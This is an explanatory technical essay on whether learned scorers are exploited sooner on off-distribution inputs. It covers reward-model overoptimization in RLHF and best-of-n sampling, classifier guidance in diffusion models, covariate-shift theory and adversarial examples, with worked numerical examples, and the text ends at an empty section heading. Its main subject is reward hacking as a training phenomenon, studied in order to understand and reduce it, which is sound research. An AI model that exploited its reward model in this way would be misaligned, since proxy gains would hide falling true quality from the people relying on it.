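# Are learned scorers exploited sooner on inputs unlike their training data? Evidence from diffusion guidance and RLHF

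## The claim, the two settings and how exploitation is measured

A scorer is a learned model used to judge or steer a generator. Examples include an image classifier that rates how much a picture looks like a horse, and a reward model that predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers use scorers when they cannot write down what they want as a formula, or when asking people about every output would cost too much. They then apply an optimizer, which is any procedure that pushes the generator's outputs towards a higher score. Some optimizers retrain the generator by reinforcement learning. Others leave it unchanged and either steer its sampling or draw many samples and keep the one with the highest score.

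A scorer only approximates the quality that people care about, so the score can keep rising after the quality has stalled or begun to fall. This is called exploitation, overoptimization or reward hacking. Researchers usually treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it strictly, as a regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The wider sense also includes cases where the true reward only plateaus.

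A common explanation of exploitation appeals to the scorer's training data. Inputs that were rare or absent in those data are off-distribution for the scorer, and the claim is that exploitation comes soonest there. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. A scorer is less accurate on inputs unlike its training data.
2. Optimization moves the generator's outputs towards such inputs.
3. Therefore, the less the training data resemble the inputs that the scorer has to judge, the less optimization it takes before quality stops rising.

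*GradCheck* (2024) demonstrated the drop in accuracy by comparing two image classifiers that differed only in their training and evaluation images. The classifier trained on clean images was right on 99.2% of clean images and 26.65% of images with varying amounts of added noise. The classifier trained on noisy images was right on 64.1% of the noisy ones. The fair benchmark for noisy images is 64.1%, because the noisiest third had no perceptible structure left for any classifier to use.

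*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of outputs moving away from the training data. If longer answers are always better in the data used to train a reward model, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. A language model trained against it then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where more words help. Gao and colleagues expected off-distribution failures of this sort to account for most of the eventual fall in quality in their experiments. But they varied factors such as the size of the reward model and the number of training comparisons, and did not vary where the comparisons came from, so their explanation remained an interpretation of the curves.

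Only the last step is about "sooner", and it does not follow from the other two. A scorer might be so inaccurate off-distribution that the optimizer cannot raise the score at all, which is failed steering rather than exploitation. Or the scorer's errors might lower quality at every level of optimization without making it peak earlier. A scorer might also be easy to exploit close to its training data. Image classifiers are known for adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that alter the classifier's output but leave the picture looking the same, and *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that steering a generator with a classifier's gradient can be read as such an attack. A proper test of the last step would apply the same optimizer to two scorers that differ only in their training distribution, then check the outputs against an independent measure of quality.

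### Diffusion sampling and classifier guidance

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Training goes in the other direction. Developers take a clean image x_0, pick a step t between 1 and T, and mix in Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The coefficient ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows, so x_1 is almost clean and x_T is almost pure noise. A neural network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε. To generate an image, the sampler draws x_T at random and works back towards x_0. At each step it draws the slightly cleaner x_{t−1} from a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ is computed from the predicted noise and whose variance Σ is either fixed or learned. The partly denoised images along the way are the noisy states.

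So far nothing makes the result a horse and not a teapot. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, added that control with a separate classifier, which estimates p(y | x_t), the probability that the noisy state x_t belongs to class y. In classifier guidance, each denoising step has an extra part. The sampler computes μ and Σ as before. It then feeds x_t to the classifier and takes the gradient of log p(y | x_t) with respect to the pixels, that is, the small change to x_t that would raise the log probability of "horse" fastest. Finally it shifts the mean in that direction:

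x_{t−1} ~ N( μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | x_t), Σ )

The factor s is the guidance weight. By Bayes' rule, the gradient towards likely images of class y is the sum of two gradients. The diffusion model has learned the first, which points towards likely images in general, and the classifier supplies the second, which points towards images that belong to y. With s = 1 and a perfect classifier, the procedure approximates drawing a picture at random from all horse pictures. A larger s has the same effect as raising p(y | x_t) to the power s, which concentrates the samples on images that the classifier rates as most likely to be horses.

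In practice, Dhariwal and Nichol needed a weight s larger than 1. When they guided an unconditional model at s = 1, their classifier gave the final samples about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but the samples did not look like that class when inspected.

There are three ways to use a scorer in this loop. Dhariwal and Nichol applied a noise-aware scorer directly to x_t. To train it, they drew a random t for each training image, added the corresponding noise, and kept the label, giving the scorer the noise level as an input. The drawback is that anyone who wants to steer by a new criterion, or who changes the noise schedule, has to train a new scorer.

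The easier alternative is to apply to x_t a scorer trained only on clean images. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* that such a classifier's accuracy dropped to chance before a quarter of the noising steps had passed. In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) call the problem a domain shift between noisy states and clean training images, and report that using an off-the-shelf network directly does not work.

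Their remedy is a third arrangement, in which the scorer is still noise-unaware but judges a cleaned-up picture. At any step, the diffusion model's noise prediction implies a one-step guess at the finished image:

x̂0 = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) / √ᾱ_t

Here ε_θ(x_t, t) is the noise that the network predicts. The scorer rates the denoised estimate x̂0, and the sampler works out how x_t should change to improve the rating. This requires tracing the gradient back through the diffusion model as well as the scorer, which takes much more memory. Bansal and colleagues' description of the method as closing the domain gap overstates what it does at the early, noisy steps. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023), in *DiffAug*, explain that the denoised estimate is an average over all the clean images that could have produced x_t. With little noise, those images look alike and the average is sharp,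 but with a lot of noise they differ greatly, and some of the estimates made from a photograph of a dog looked more like buildings. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, similarly object that the early estimate often doesn't match the image the sampler finally produces, so the gradient improves the wrong picture.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

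The second setting is language model training, where the generator is called the policy and the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides RLHF into three stages.

It begins with comparisons. A policy that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers writes two responses to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model R to these judgements. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response y_0 to response y_1 for prompt x is

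P(y_0 preferred to y_1) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( R(x, y_1) − R(x, y_0) ) )

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the initial policy scored zero on average.

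In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point, so that the quantity to maximize is

R(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_init(y | x) ]

where π is the current policy, π_init is the policy before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved. It is zero at the start and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that its earlier version would rarely have written. The reward model learned from the earlier version's answers, so a rising KL divergence also suggests, as Wolf and colleagues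 point out, that the reward model is now judging text unlike its training data.

Iterated RLHF is meant to keep the reward model up to date with this drift. After a round of reinforcement learning, the newest policy generates new pairs of answers, people compare them, and developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons before optimizing again. The current policy's answers are in-distribution for the new reward model at the start of each round, but they begin to drift away again as soon as training changes the policy.

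Retraining also tends to change more than the distribution. Developers can fit the new reward model to the latest comparisons alone or to all those collected so far. If they pool the data and each round adds the same number of comparisons, the reward model in the fourth round learns from four times as many as in the first. A later peak might then come from having more data, regardless of which policy wrote the answers. Developers can also either restart the policy from its original state each round or continue training it from where the last round ended.

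### Measuring where quality peaks

A scorer is exploited sooner when true quality peaks at a lower optimization pressure. To check this, a researcher needs a measure of pressure and a measure of quality that does not depend on the scorer.

The natural measure of pressure is the guidance weight s in guided diffusion, and the KL divergence or the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. When picking the best of n samples, the standard formula for the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

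True quality is harder to come by, since human judgements are slow and costly. Gao and colleagues got round this by letting a large reward model play the part of the human. This gold reward model labelled the comparisons, much smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers optimized against the small ones while recording the gold reward. It first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold reward well:

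- best of n: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later decline (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best of n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The peak's position depends only on the ratio of α to β, so a scorer can peak early either because its errors grow quickly as the policy moves away, which raises β, or because it learned little about quality in the first place, which lowers α. Gao and colleagues tie off-distribution failure mainly to β, so an early peak alone does not show that the scorer's training distribution caused it. The peak's position also does not determine its height, since doubling both coefficients doubles the best quality reached but leaves the peak at the same d.

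The number of training comparisons matters too. Aouad and colleagues derived a rule in which the KL divergence that a policy can safely reach grows with the logarithm of that number. Under the rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises that limit by about six nats, which is roughly the KL divergence from picking the best of 1,000 samples. A fair comparison between two scorers therefore has to hold the amount of data fixed.

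None of the pressure scales is comparable across all settings. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, and they advise against using KL to compare different optimizers. Within reinforcement learning, they found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, so a peak at twice the steps is a peak at about four times the KL. In their runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It held the policy back without changing the gold reward at a given KL, though they warn that this could depend on training settings. The guidance weight is also hard to compare across scorers because it multiplies a gradient whose size differs from one scorer to the next. The same weight, such as s = 5, may push much harder with one classifier than with another.

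Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones using the internal features of a standard image-recognition network. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. FID depends on both the realism of individual images and the variety among them, so a worsening FID is not enough to show exploitation. When Dhariwal and Nichol guided a diffusion model that already took class labels, its FID improved from 10.94 without guidance to 4.59 at a weight of 1, then worsened to 9.11 at a weight of 10. Across the same three settings, precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.69 to 0.82 to 0.88, while recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, fell from 0.63 to 0.52 to 0.32. The images were losing variety, which a high guidance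 weight would cause even with a perfect classifier, although the FID curve looks just like exploitation. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, lists this loss of diversity as an ordinary drawback of the method.

A turn in FID is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. Samples that score well but miss the target are better evidence. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which guidance toward the class "indigo bird" failed even though the loss from a classifier trained on clean images was low.

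### Three kinds of mismatch

"Unlike its training data" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

The noise in x_t, the noisy intermediate image, is unfamiliar to a scorer trained on clean images. Noise-aware training addresses this by adding noised images to the training set.

The same clean-trained scorer can instead rate x̂0, a blurred estimate of the final picture. Most of the noise is gone from x̂0, but it is an average of many possible pictures, so it doesn't look like a normal one. Noise-aware training gives a scorer no practice on such averages, but Sastry and colleagues provided that practice by training classifiers on them.

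Optimization drift is the movement of samples away from normal ones as the optimizer raises the score. It is the usual worry in RLHF, and retraining on the policy's own samples addresses it. It also happens in diffusion, where Bansal and colleagues observed that a high guidance strength can move an image away from realistic pictures faster than the denoiser can bring it back. Noise-aware scorers are not exempt, because they are trained on ordinary images with noise added, whereas the sampler gives them noisy states that their own gradients have already altered. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) makes part of this gap explicit in its definitions. The classifier's loss is an average over noised data of every class, but the error that matters for guidance is an average over noised data of the requested class alone.

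| Scorer and what it rates | Unfamiliar noise | Blurred estimates | Optimization drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware, on x_t | no | no | yes |
| Noise-unaware, on x_t | yes | no | yes |
| Noise-unaware, on x̂0 | mostly removed | yes | yes |
| Frozen reward model, on finished text | no | no | yes, growing with training |
| Reward model retrained on policy samples | no | no | reduced at each retraining |

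Unfamiliar noise and blurred estimates are present from the first sampling step, even without optimization, whereas drift occurs only because of optimization. Comparing noise-aware with noise-unaware scorers therefore mostly varies a mismatch that is present from the start, while comparing retrained with frozen reward models varies one that grows during optimization. The claim about exploitation could hold for one kind of mismatch and fail for the other.

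## Theory: why a scorer fitted on one distribution misleads on another

In statistics, covariate shift means that a model's inputs come from a different distribution than its training inputs, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. This happens in RLHF because reinforcement learning changes the answers the policy writes without changing how a person would judge a given pair of answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this framing to argue that overoptimization would persist even if developers had unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers.

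### A scorer that cannot represent the true reward

The argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters θ reproduces the human reward exactly. Write L_π(θ) for the average Bradley–Terry loss when policy π writes both answers in each comparison. The argument then has four steps:

1. Developers fit the reward model to answers written by π_init. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, the fit approaches θ°, the parameters with the lowest possible loss under π_init. Because the model is misspecified, θ° is a compromise that favours accuracy on the answers π_init writes often.
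2. Reinforcement learning turns π_init into a new policy π. The best guide for improving π further would be θ*, the parameters with the lowest loss under π.
3. By definition, L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ*). The two sides are certain to be equal when π = π_init, which typically holds only for the first update.
4. The reinforcement learning algorithm computes its updates from θ°, so their direction is generally wrong as well. The policy that is best under θ° earns at most as much reward, as measured by θ*, as the policy that is best under θ*.

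Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it would not reach the right value even with unlimited data. Here, more comparisons from π_init give a more precise estimate of θ°, but θ° is itself the wrong value.

The inequality in step 3 doesn't show how large the gap is or how fast it grows. A misspecified scorer could stay nearly right under a large change of distribution, or go wrong under a small one. So the argument explains how such a change can mislead an optimizer, but not whether it makes true quality peak sooner.

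### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, as iterated RLHF does. Importance weighting tries to get the same effect from the old ones. If the new policy would produce a certain pair of answers three times as often as the old policy did, that pair counts three times in the loss. For a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the weight is

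w = [ π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x) ] / [ π_init(y_w | x) · π_init(y_l | x) ]

The distribution of prompts and the human's probability of preferring y_w appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The weighted average loss on the old data then equals, in expectation, the unweighted average loss on comparisons from π. This requires that π_init could have written anything π writes, which is true of language models because they give every possible answer a nonzero probability. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) note in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that the ratio is generally unknown in covariate shift problems, so researchers have to estimate it. In RLHF, developers can compute it directly from the two policies' probabilities.

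Let θ̃ be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on N comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_π(θ̃) − L_π(θ*) ≤ 4W · ℜ_N + W · C · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / N )

ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well this family of reward models could fit random labels on N comparisons. C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and W is the largest possible weight. Both terms on the right shrink to zero as N grows, so the weighted fit approaches θ*. For the unweighted fit, the analysis gives only an upper limit on the excess loss. That limit does not shrink to zero, so a lasting gap is possible but not proven in any particular case.

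The bound loosens as W grows, because W multiplies both terms. With W = 1, the formula is the ordinary bound for data without shift. The second term falls with the square root of N, so keeping it constant takes W² times as many comparisons. Weights can become very large for text. If a policy makes each of the 100 tokens in an answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times more likely, and a pair of such answers has a weight of about 17,000.

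Practitioners therefore flatten the weights, usually by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1 (*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, 2024). Lower powers reduce the variance but bring back some of the bias. Ackermann and colleagues used a power of 0.001 in their language model experiments, where the method beat ordinary RLHF. This power turns a weight of one million into about 1.014, so those experiments tested a much weaker correction than the one in the theorem.

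### A worked example

Suppose an answer is a single number x and its true reward is 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1. The policy draws x from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation 0.5, and training can change only m. The scorer is a straight line, so it cannot represent the curved reward. Developers fit it by least squares to unlimited samples.

The mean true reward of the policy is 2m − m² − 0.25. The KL divergence from the starting policy at m = 0 is m²/(2 · 0.5²) = 2m². The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of x with the true reward divided by the variance of x, which equals 2 − 2m. At m = 0 the line is 2x − 0.25, and it explains 89% of the variance in true reward among the starting policy's samples, so it would look like a good scorer.

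| m | KL (nats) | Mean true reward | Mean score from the line frozen at m = 0 | Slope of a line refitted at this m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 2.75 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.25 | 3.75 | −2 |

The frozen line gives a higher score to a larger x everywhere, so the optimizer keeps moving the policy to the right. True reward peaks at m = 1, after 2 nats of KL divergence, and returns to its starting value at m = 2, after 8 nats, while the score keeps rising. A KL penalty of strength β stops the policy at m = 1/(2β), which is the peak if β is 0.5 and m = 2 if β is 0.25.

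Refitting corrects the direction. At m = 0.5 the new slope is 1, so the policy still moves right, but with a weaker push. At m = 1 the slope is 0 and the policy stops. A single refit at m = 0.5 isn't enough, because a line with slope 1 also rises forever. Pooling old and new data weakens the correction. A line fitted to equal amounts of data from m = 0 and m = 1 has slope 1, so it would still push the policy right when it is already at the peak.

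Now suppose developers keep the data centred on m = 0 but spread them more widely, with a standard deviation of 2. Answers near x = 2 are then common in the training data, so they are no longer off-distribution. But the slope is still 2, because the formula 2 − 2m does not depend on the width of the distribution, and the optimizer exploits the scorer in exactly the same way. Re-centring the data helps here, but widening them does not. Retraining a reward model on the latest policy's answers re-centres its data. Adding noised images to a classifier's training set is closer to widening, although a noise-aware classifier also receives the noise level and can treat each level differently.

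The example does not yet show exploitation happening *sooner*. When the policy can only move along a line, every scorer with a positive slope moves it through the same values of m, so true reward peaks at 2 nats for all of them. The scorer determines whether the policy overshoots that peak. The peak can shift only if the policy can also move in a second direction that adds KL divergence without increasing true reward.

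Suppose each answer also has a second number z, independent of x and with the same spread, and the true reward is 2x − x² + 2z − 4z². The best value of z is 0.25. A linear scorer frozen at the start has slope 2 in both directions, so the policy raises x and z equally, and true reward peaks at 0.64 nats with a gain of 0.80 over the start. If developers refit the scorer at that point, its slope in the z direction turns negative. The policy then lowers z toward its best value while still raising x, and true reward peaks at 0.87 nats with a gain of 1.09. If they refit at every small step, the policy reaches the optimum at about 2.1 nats, with a gain of 1.25, and stays there. In this two-dimensional example, the more outdated scorer is exploited sooner in the strict sense.

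Importance weighting could in principle replace the new samples. In the one-dimensional example, weighting the original data by exp(4mx − 2m²) makes them count as if they came from the policy with mean m, and the fitted slope becomes the correct 2 − 2m. But this weight has no maximum, so W is infinite and the bound above does not apply. Other guarantees need only a finite average of the squared weight, a condition that *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes as often unmet in practice. The condition holds here, but the average is e^(4m²), which grows very quickly, from about 2.7 at m = 0.5 to 55 at m = 1 and 8.9 million at m = 2. Dividing the number of samples by this average gives roughly how many the weighted fit effectively uses. A thousand samples from the starting policy therefore count as about 18 for a scorer at the peak (m = 1), and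 as effectively none at m = 2.

### When the scorer can represent the truth

Most of this trouble arises because the scorer is a straight line. If it were a quadratic, unlimited data from m = 0 would recover 2x − x² exactly, the score would peak where the true reward does, and the policy would stop at m = 1 without any refitting. Fitting a straight line to a quadratic with symmetric data is also a special case in which the slope does not depend on the width of the data. Extending the data only to the right would have lowered the slope.

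Gogolashvili and colleagues trace the general result to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who showed in 2000 that a misspecified model needs the importance weighting correction under covariate shift but a well-specified one does not. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the result for well-specified models by proving that, for a broad class of them, ordinary fitting to the training distribution is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Consistent with this, the method for choosing how strongly to weight that Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) propose in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* settles close to ordinary least squares when the model is correct.

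Even a well-specified scorer needs ample data, because it has to extrapolate from what it has seen. In Ge and colleagues' formula, the expected error on the new distribution is proportional to a number that compares how informative the two distributions are about the scorer's parameters, divided by the number of samples. For a quadratic scorer fitted to noisy labels at m = 0, that number is 3 at the starting policy, 23 at m = 1 and 179 at m = 2. To be as accurate at m = 2 as at the starting policy, the scorer would need about 60 times as much data, which is a lot but far less than the millions that importance weighting calls for.

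Researchers disagree about whether real reward models are misspecified enough for this to matter. Ackermann and colleagues treat misspecification as the general case. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest that extra parameters make a model more robust to covariate shift by bringing it closer to the well-specified case, but they note that large models can still be misspecified, for instance when the true function has jumps and the model can only produce smooth functions. These theories do not establish how closely a given reward model matches human judgement on unlabelled answers.

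The rise and fall of true reward does not depend on the straight line. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under common conditions, the true reward from methods such as best-of-n sampling either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Only the third case has a peak that could come earlier or later.

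### Low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same distribution as the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much assurance this gives. According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary of the result, a reward model with a small training error can, under distribution shift, lead to a policy with large regret, meaning that it earns much less true reward than the best policy.

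A scorer with a low average error can still make a few large errors, and an optimizer may select the answers where they occur because it searches for the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF, explains that held-out accuracy measures error over typical answers, but the outcome depends on the error at the answers the optimizer selects.

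Suppose one in 10,000 answers from the starting policy is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the scorer gives it a perfect 1. The scorer rates all other answers correctly, and none of them reaches 1. Its mean squared error on the starting policy's answers is only 0.0001, but best-of-n sampling picks the worthless answer whenever it is among the n candidates. The chance of that is about 1% for n = 100, 10% for n = 1,000 and 63% for n = 10,000, where the KL divergence from the starting policy is about 8 nats.

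Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on answers from the starting policy. Their upper bound on the regret of best-of-n sampling has two parts. The first falls roughly as 1/n, because more candidates make a good answer among them more likely. The second grows as √(n · ε²), because more candidates also bring in rare answers on which the scorer may be badly wrong. They also showed that for every n there are cases in which the regret actually is about as large as the second part, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the two parts balance when n is proportional to ε^(−2/3), so halving ε allows only about 1.6 times as many candidates.

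They also proved that any method of selecting answers with an imperfect scorer has, in the worst case, a regret of at least ¼ · √(K · ε²) against a target policy π*. Here K is the average of π*/π_init over the target policy's own answers, so it is large when the starting policy rarely produces those answers. In the Gaussian example, K equals e^(4m²), the same number that makes importance weighting so inefficient.

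These are worst cases, and the conclusion depends on how the scorer's error is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures error by how often the scorer misranks two typical answers, and quality by how often the chosen answer beats a fresh sample from the starting policy. By these measures, best-of-n sampling is optimal if n is well chosen, but exploitation is still possible at large n.

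The claim about exploitation is right that the harmful answers are off-distribution, since they are rare under the starting policy. But the policy's distance from the training data is not enough to predict the peak. Two scorers with the same training distribution and the same average error can peak at very different pressures, depending on whether they overestimate rare answers.

### Errors close to the training data

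Adversarial examples, images with barely visible changes that fool classifiers, are a more direct objection. If the optimizer can find one near every training image, it can exploit the scorer without moving far from the training data.

Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem more than a decade after their discovery. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report on a standard image classifier that was right on 94.78% of ordinary test images and on 0% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They explain the failure by the dimension of the set of inputs that such a classifier confidently assigns to one class. For small colour images with 3,072 pixel values, they estimated this dimension at about 3,060, whereas the natural images of a class vary along only about 20 dimensions.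 The classifier's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space of possible images that part of it lies close to any picture, including pictures of trucks and plain noise.

One reply is that these inputs are off-distribution, despite how they look. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) trained a generative model to estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. Adversarial images were typically several orders of magnitude less probable than ordinary ones, and the paper concluded that they fool classifiers mainly because of covariate shift. Moving the images back towards more probable ones raised accuracy against the strongest attack tested from 32% to 70% on one dataset. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) explains how an image can be so close to an ordinary one and yet so improbable. If natural images occupy a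 thin, low-dimensional surface (a manifold) within the space of all pixel values, a tiny step in any of a great many directions leaves that surface.

Experiments with artificial data, where researchers know exactly which surface the data lie on, support the reply. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples left the surface at almost a right angle. Examples that stayed on the surface were significantly harder to find, and the paper treats them as ordinary generalization errors, which more training data reduces. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) tested a classifier trained on 66 million samples and found that restricting the search to the surface made the attack over 90% less effective.

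Staying on the surface is not always safe, though. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points, but a targeted search along the spheres found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Every point on a given sphere was equally probable in training, so low probability cannot explain these errors. They proved that for this dataset the closeness follows from the error rate alone. By their formula, if any model is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.1.

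Whether adversarial examples refute the claim depends on what "unlike" means. If it means far away, they refute it as a general rule, since exploitation can begin a barely visible distance from a training image. If it means improbable, many of them fit the claim, but the claim then predicts much less. Song and colleagues found that random noise also pushed images out of the training distribution but harmed accuracy less. Conversely, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports misclassified images to which a generative model assigned a higher probability than to the originals. Low probability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for failure. It also matters whether the optimizer can find and follow a direction toward the scorer's errors, as a gradient is designed to do and random noise rarely does.

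The claim also risks being circular, because almost any exploited input will be improbable by some measure chosen afterwards. To test it, researchers need to fix a measure of unlikeness before looking at the scorer's mistakes. They could use the amount of noise in an image, or a comparison with the policy that generated the training answers.

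## What noise-aware training changes besides the input distribution

Training a classifier on noisy images makes noisy inputs familiar to it, but also changes which quantity it estimates and how smoothly its output varies. Either of these other changes could improve guidance by itself. This complicates an obvious test of the claim in diffusion, which is to guide the same model with a noise-aware and a noise-unaware classifier and see whose images deteriorate at a lower guidance weight. If the noise-unaware classifier does worse, its unfamiliarity with noisy inputs may not be the cause.

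### The exact guidance term

Suppose a loss is low for the clean images developers want, and they aim to sample images with probability proportional to p(x_0) · exp(−loss(x_0)), where p(x_0) is the distribution of ordinary images. If the loss is −log p(y | x_0), then exp(−loss(x_0)) is the probability that x_0 belongs to class y, and the target is the distribution of images of that class.

To reach the target, the sampler has to follow the log density of *noised* target images at every step. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out that density. Adding noise to target images produces x_t with a density proportional to

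∫ p(x_t | x_0) · p(x_0) · exp(−loss(x_0)) dx_0

By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | x_0) · p(x_0) equals p(x_t) · p(x_0 | x_t). The factor p(x_t) does not depend on x_0, so it comes out of the integral and leaves

p_target(x_t) ∝ p(x_t) · E[ exp(−loss(x_0)) | x_t ]

The expectation is an average over all the clean images that could have produced x_t, weighted by how probable each one is. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

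∇ log p_target(x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log E[ exp(−loss(x_0)) | x_t ]

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second is the exact guidance term.

For a class y, the expectation is the average of p(y | x_0), which equals p(y | x_t). A noise-aware classifier learns p(y | x_t) because the usual cross-entropy loss is lowest when the output matches how often such noisy images carry each label. Lu and colleagues note that the classifier's gradient is exact with unlimited data and capacity.

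Training on noisy inputs doesn't guarantee an exact guidance gradient. When developers steer by a reward and have no class labels, they often train a network on x_t to predict loss(x_0) by least squares. The best such prediction is the average loss, E[loss(x_0) | x_t], but exact guidance requires −log E[exp(−loss(x_0)) | x_t]. Lu and colleagues show that the resulting gradient is therefore inexact however much data the network learns from. If developers multiply the loss by a strength β, the difference between the two quantities is approximately β²/2 times the variance of the loss among the clean images compatible with x_t when β is small. It is negligible for weak guidance but grows quickly with β. In a two-dimensional test, Lu and colleagues' exact method had its clearest advantage at large β. A scorer trained on noisy inputs can therefore still become less accurate as guidance gets stronger.

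Conversely, a scorer trained only on clean images could in principle supply the exact term, which depends only on how it rates clean images. An identity in *Efficient Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Noisy Inverse Problems* (2025) makes this concrete. In the notation used here, it is

∇ log p(y | x_t) = √ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ( E[x_0 | x_t, y] − x̂0 )

The right-hand side compares the average compatible image of class y with the average of all compatible images. A developer could estimate this difference by completing the image many times from the same x_t with a random sampler, rating each result with the classifier, and subtracting the plain average of the images from their average weighted by class probability. The classifier would rate only ordinary-looking images, and the developer would not need its gradient. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*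 (2026) proposes a similar gradient-free method, which rewrites the exact term as a reward-weighted average and estimates it from samples.

The obstacle is the amount of computation, since each step would require many complete sampling runs. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves that no faster method works in general for the related task of reconstructing an image from a noisy measurement. Practical methods either miss the correct distribution or can take prohibitively long. One faster substitute scores random Gaussian variations of x̂0 instead of finished images. Shen and colleagues object that in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, nearly all such variations lie on a thin shell around x̂0, which may contain no natural images.

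### Two images behind one noisy state

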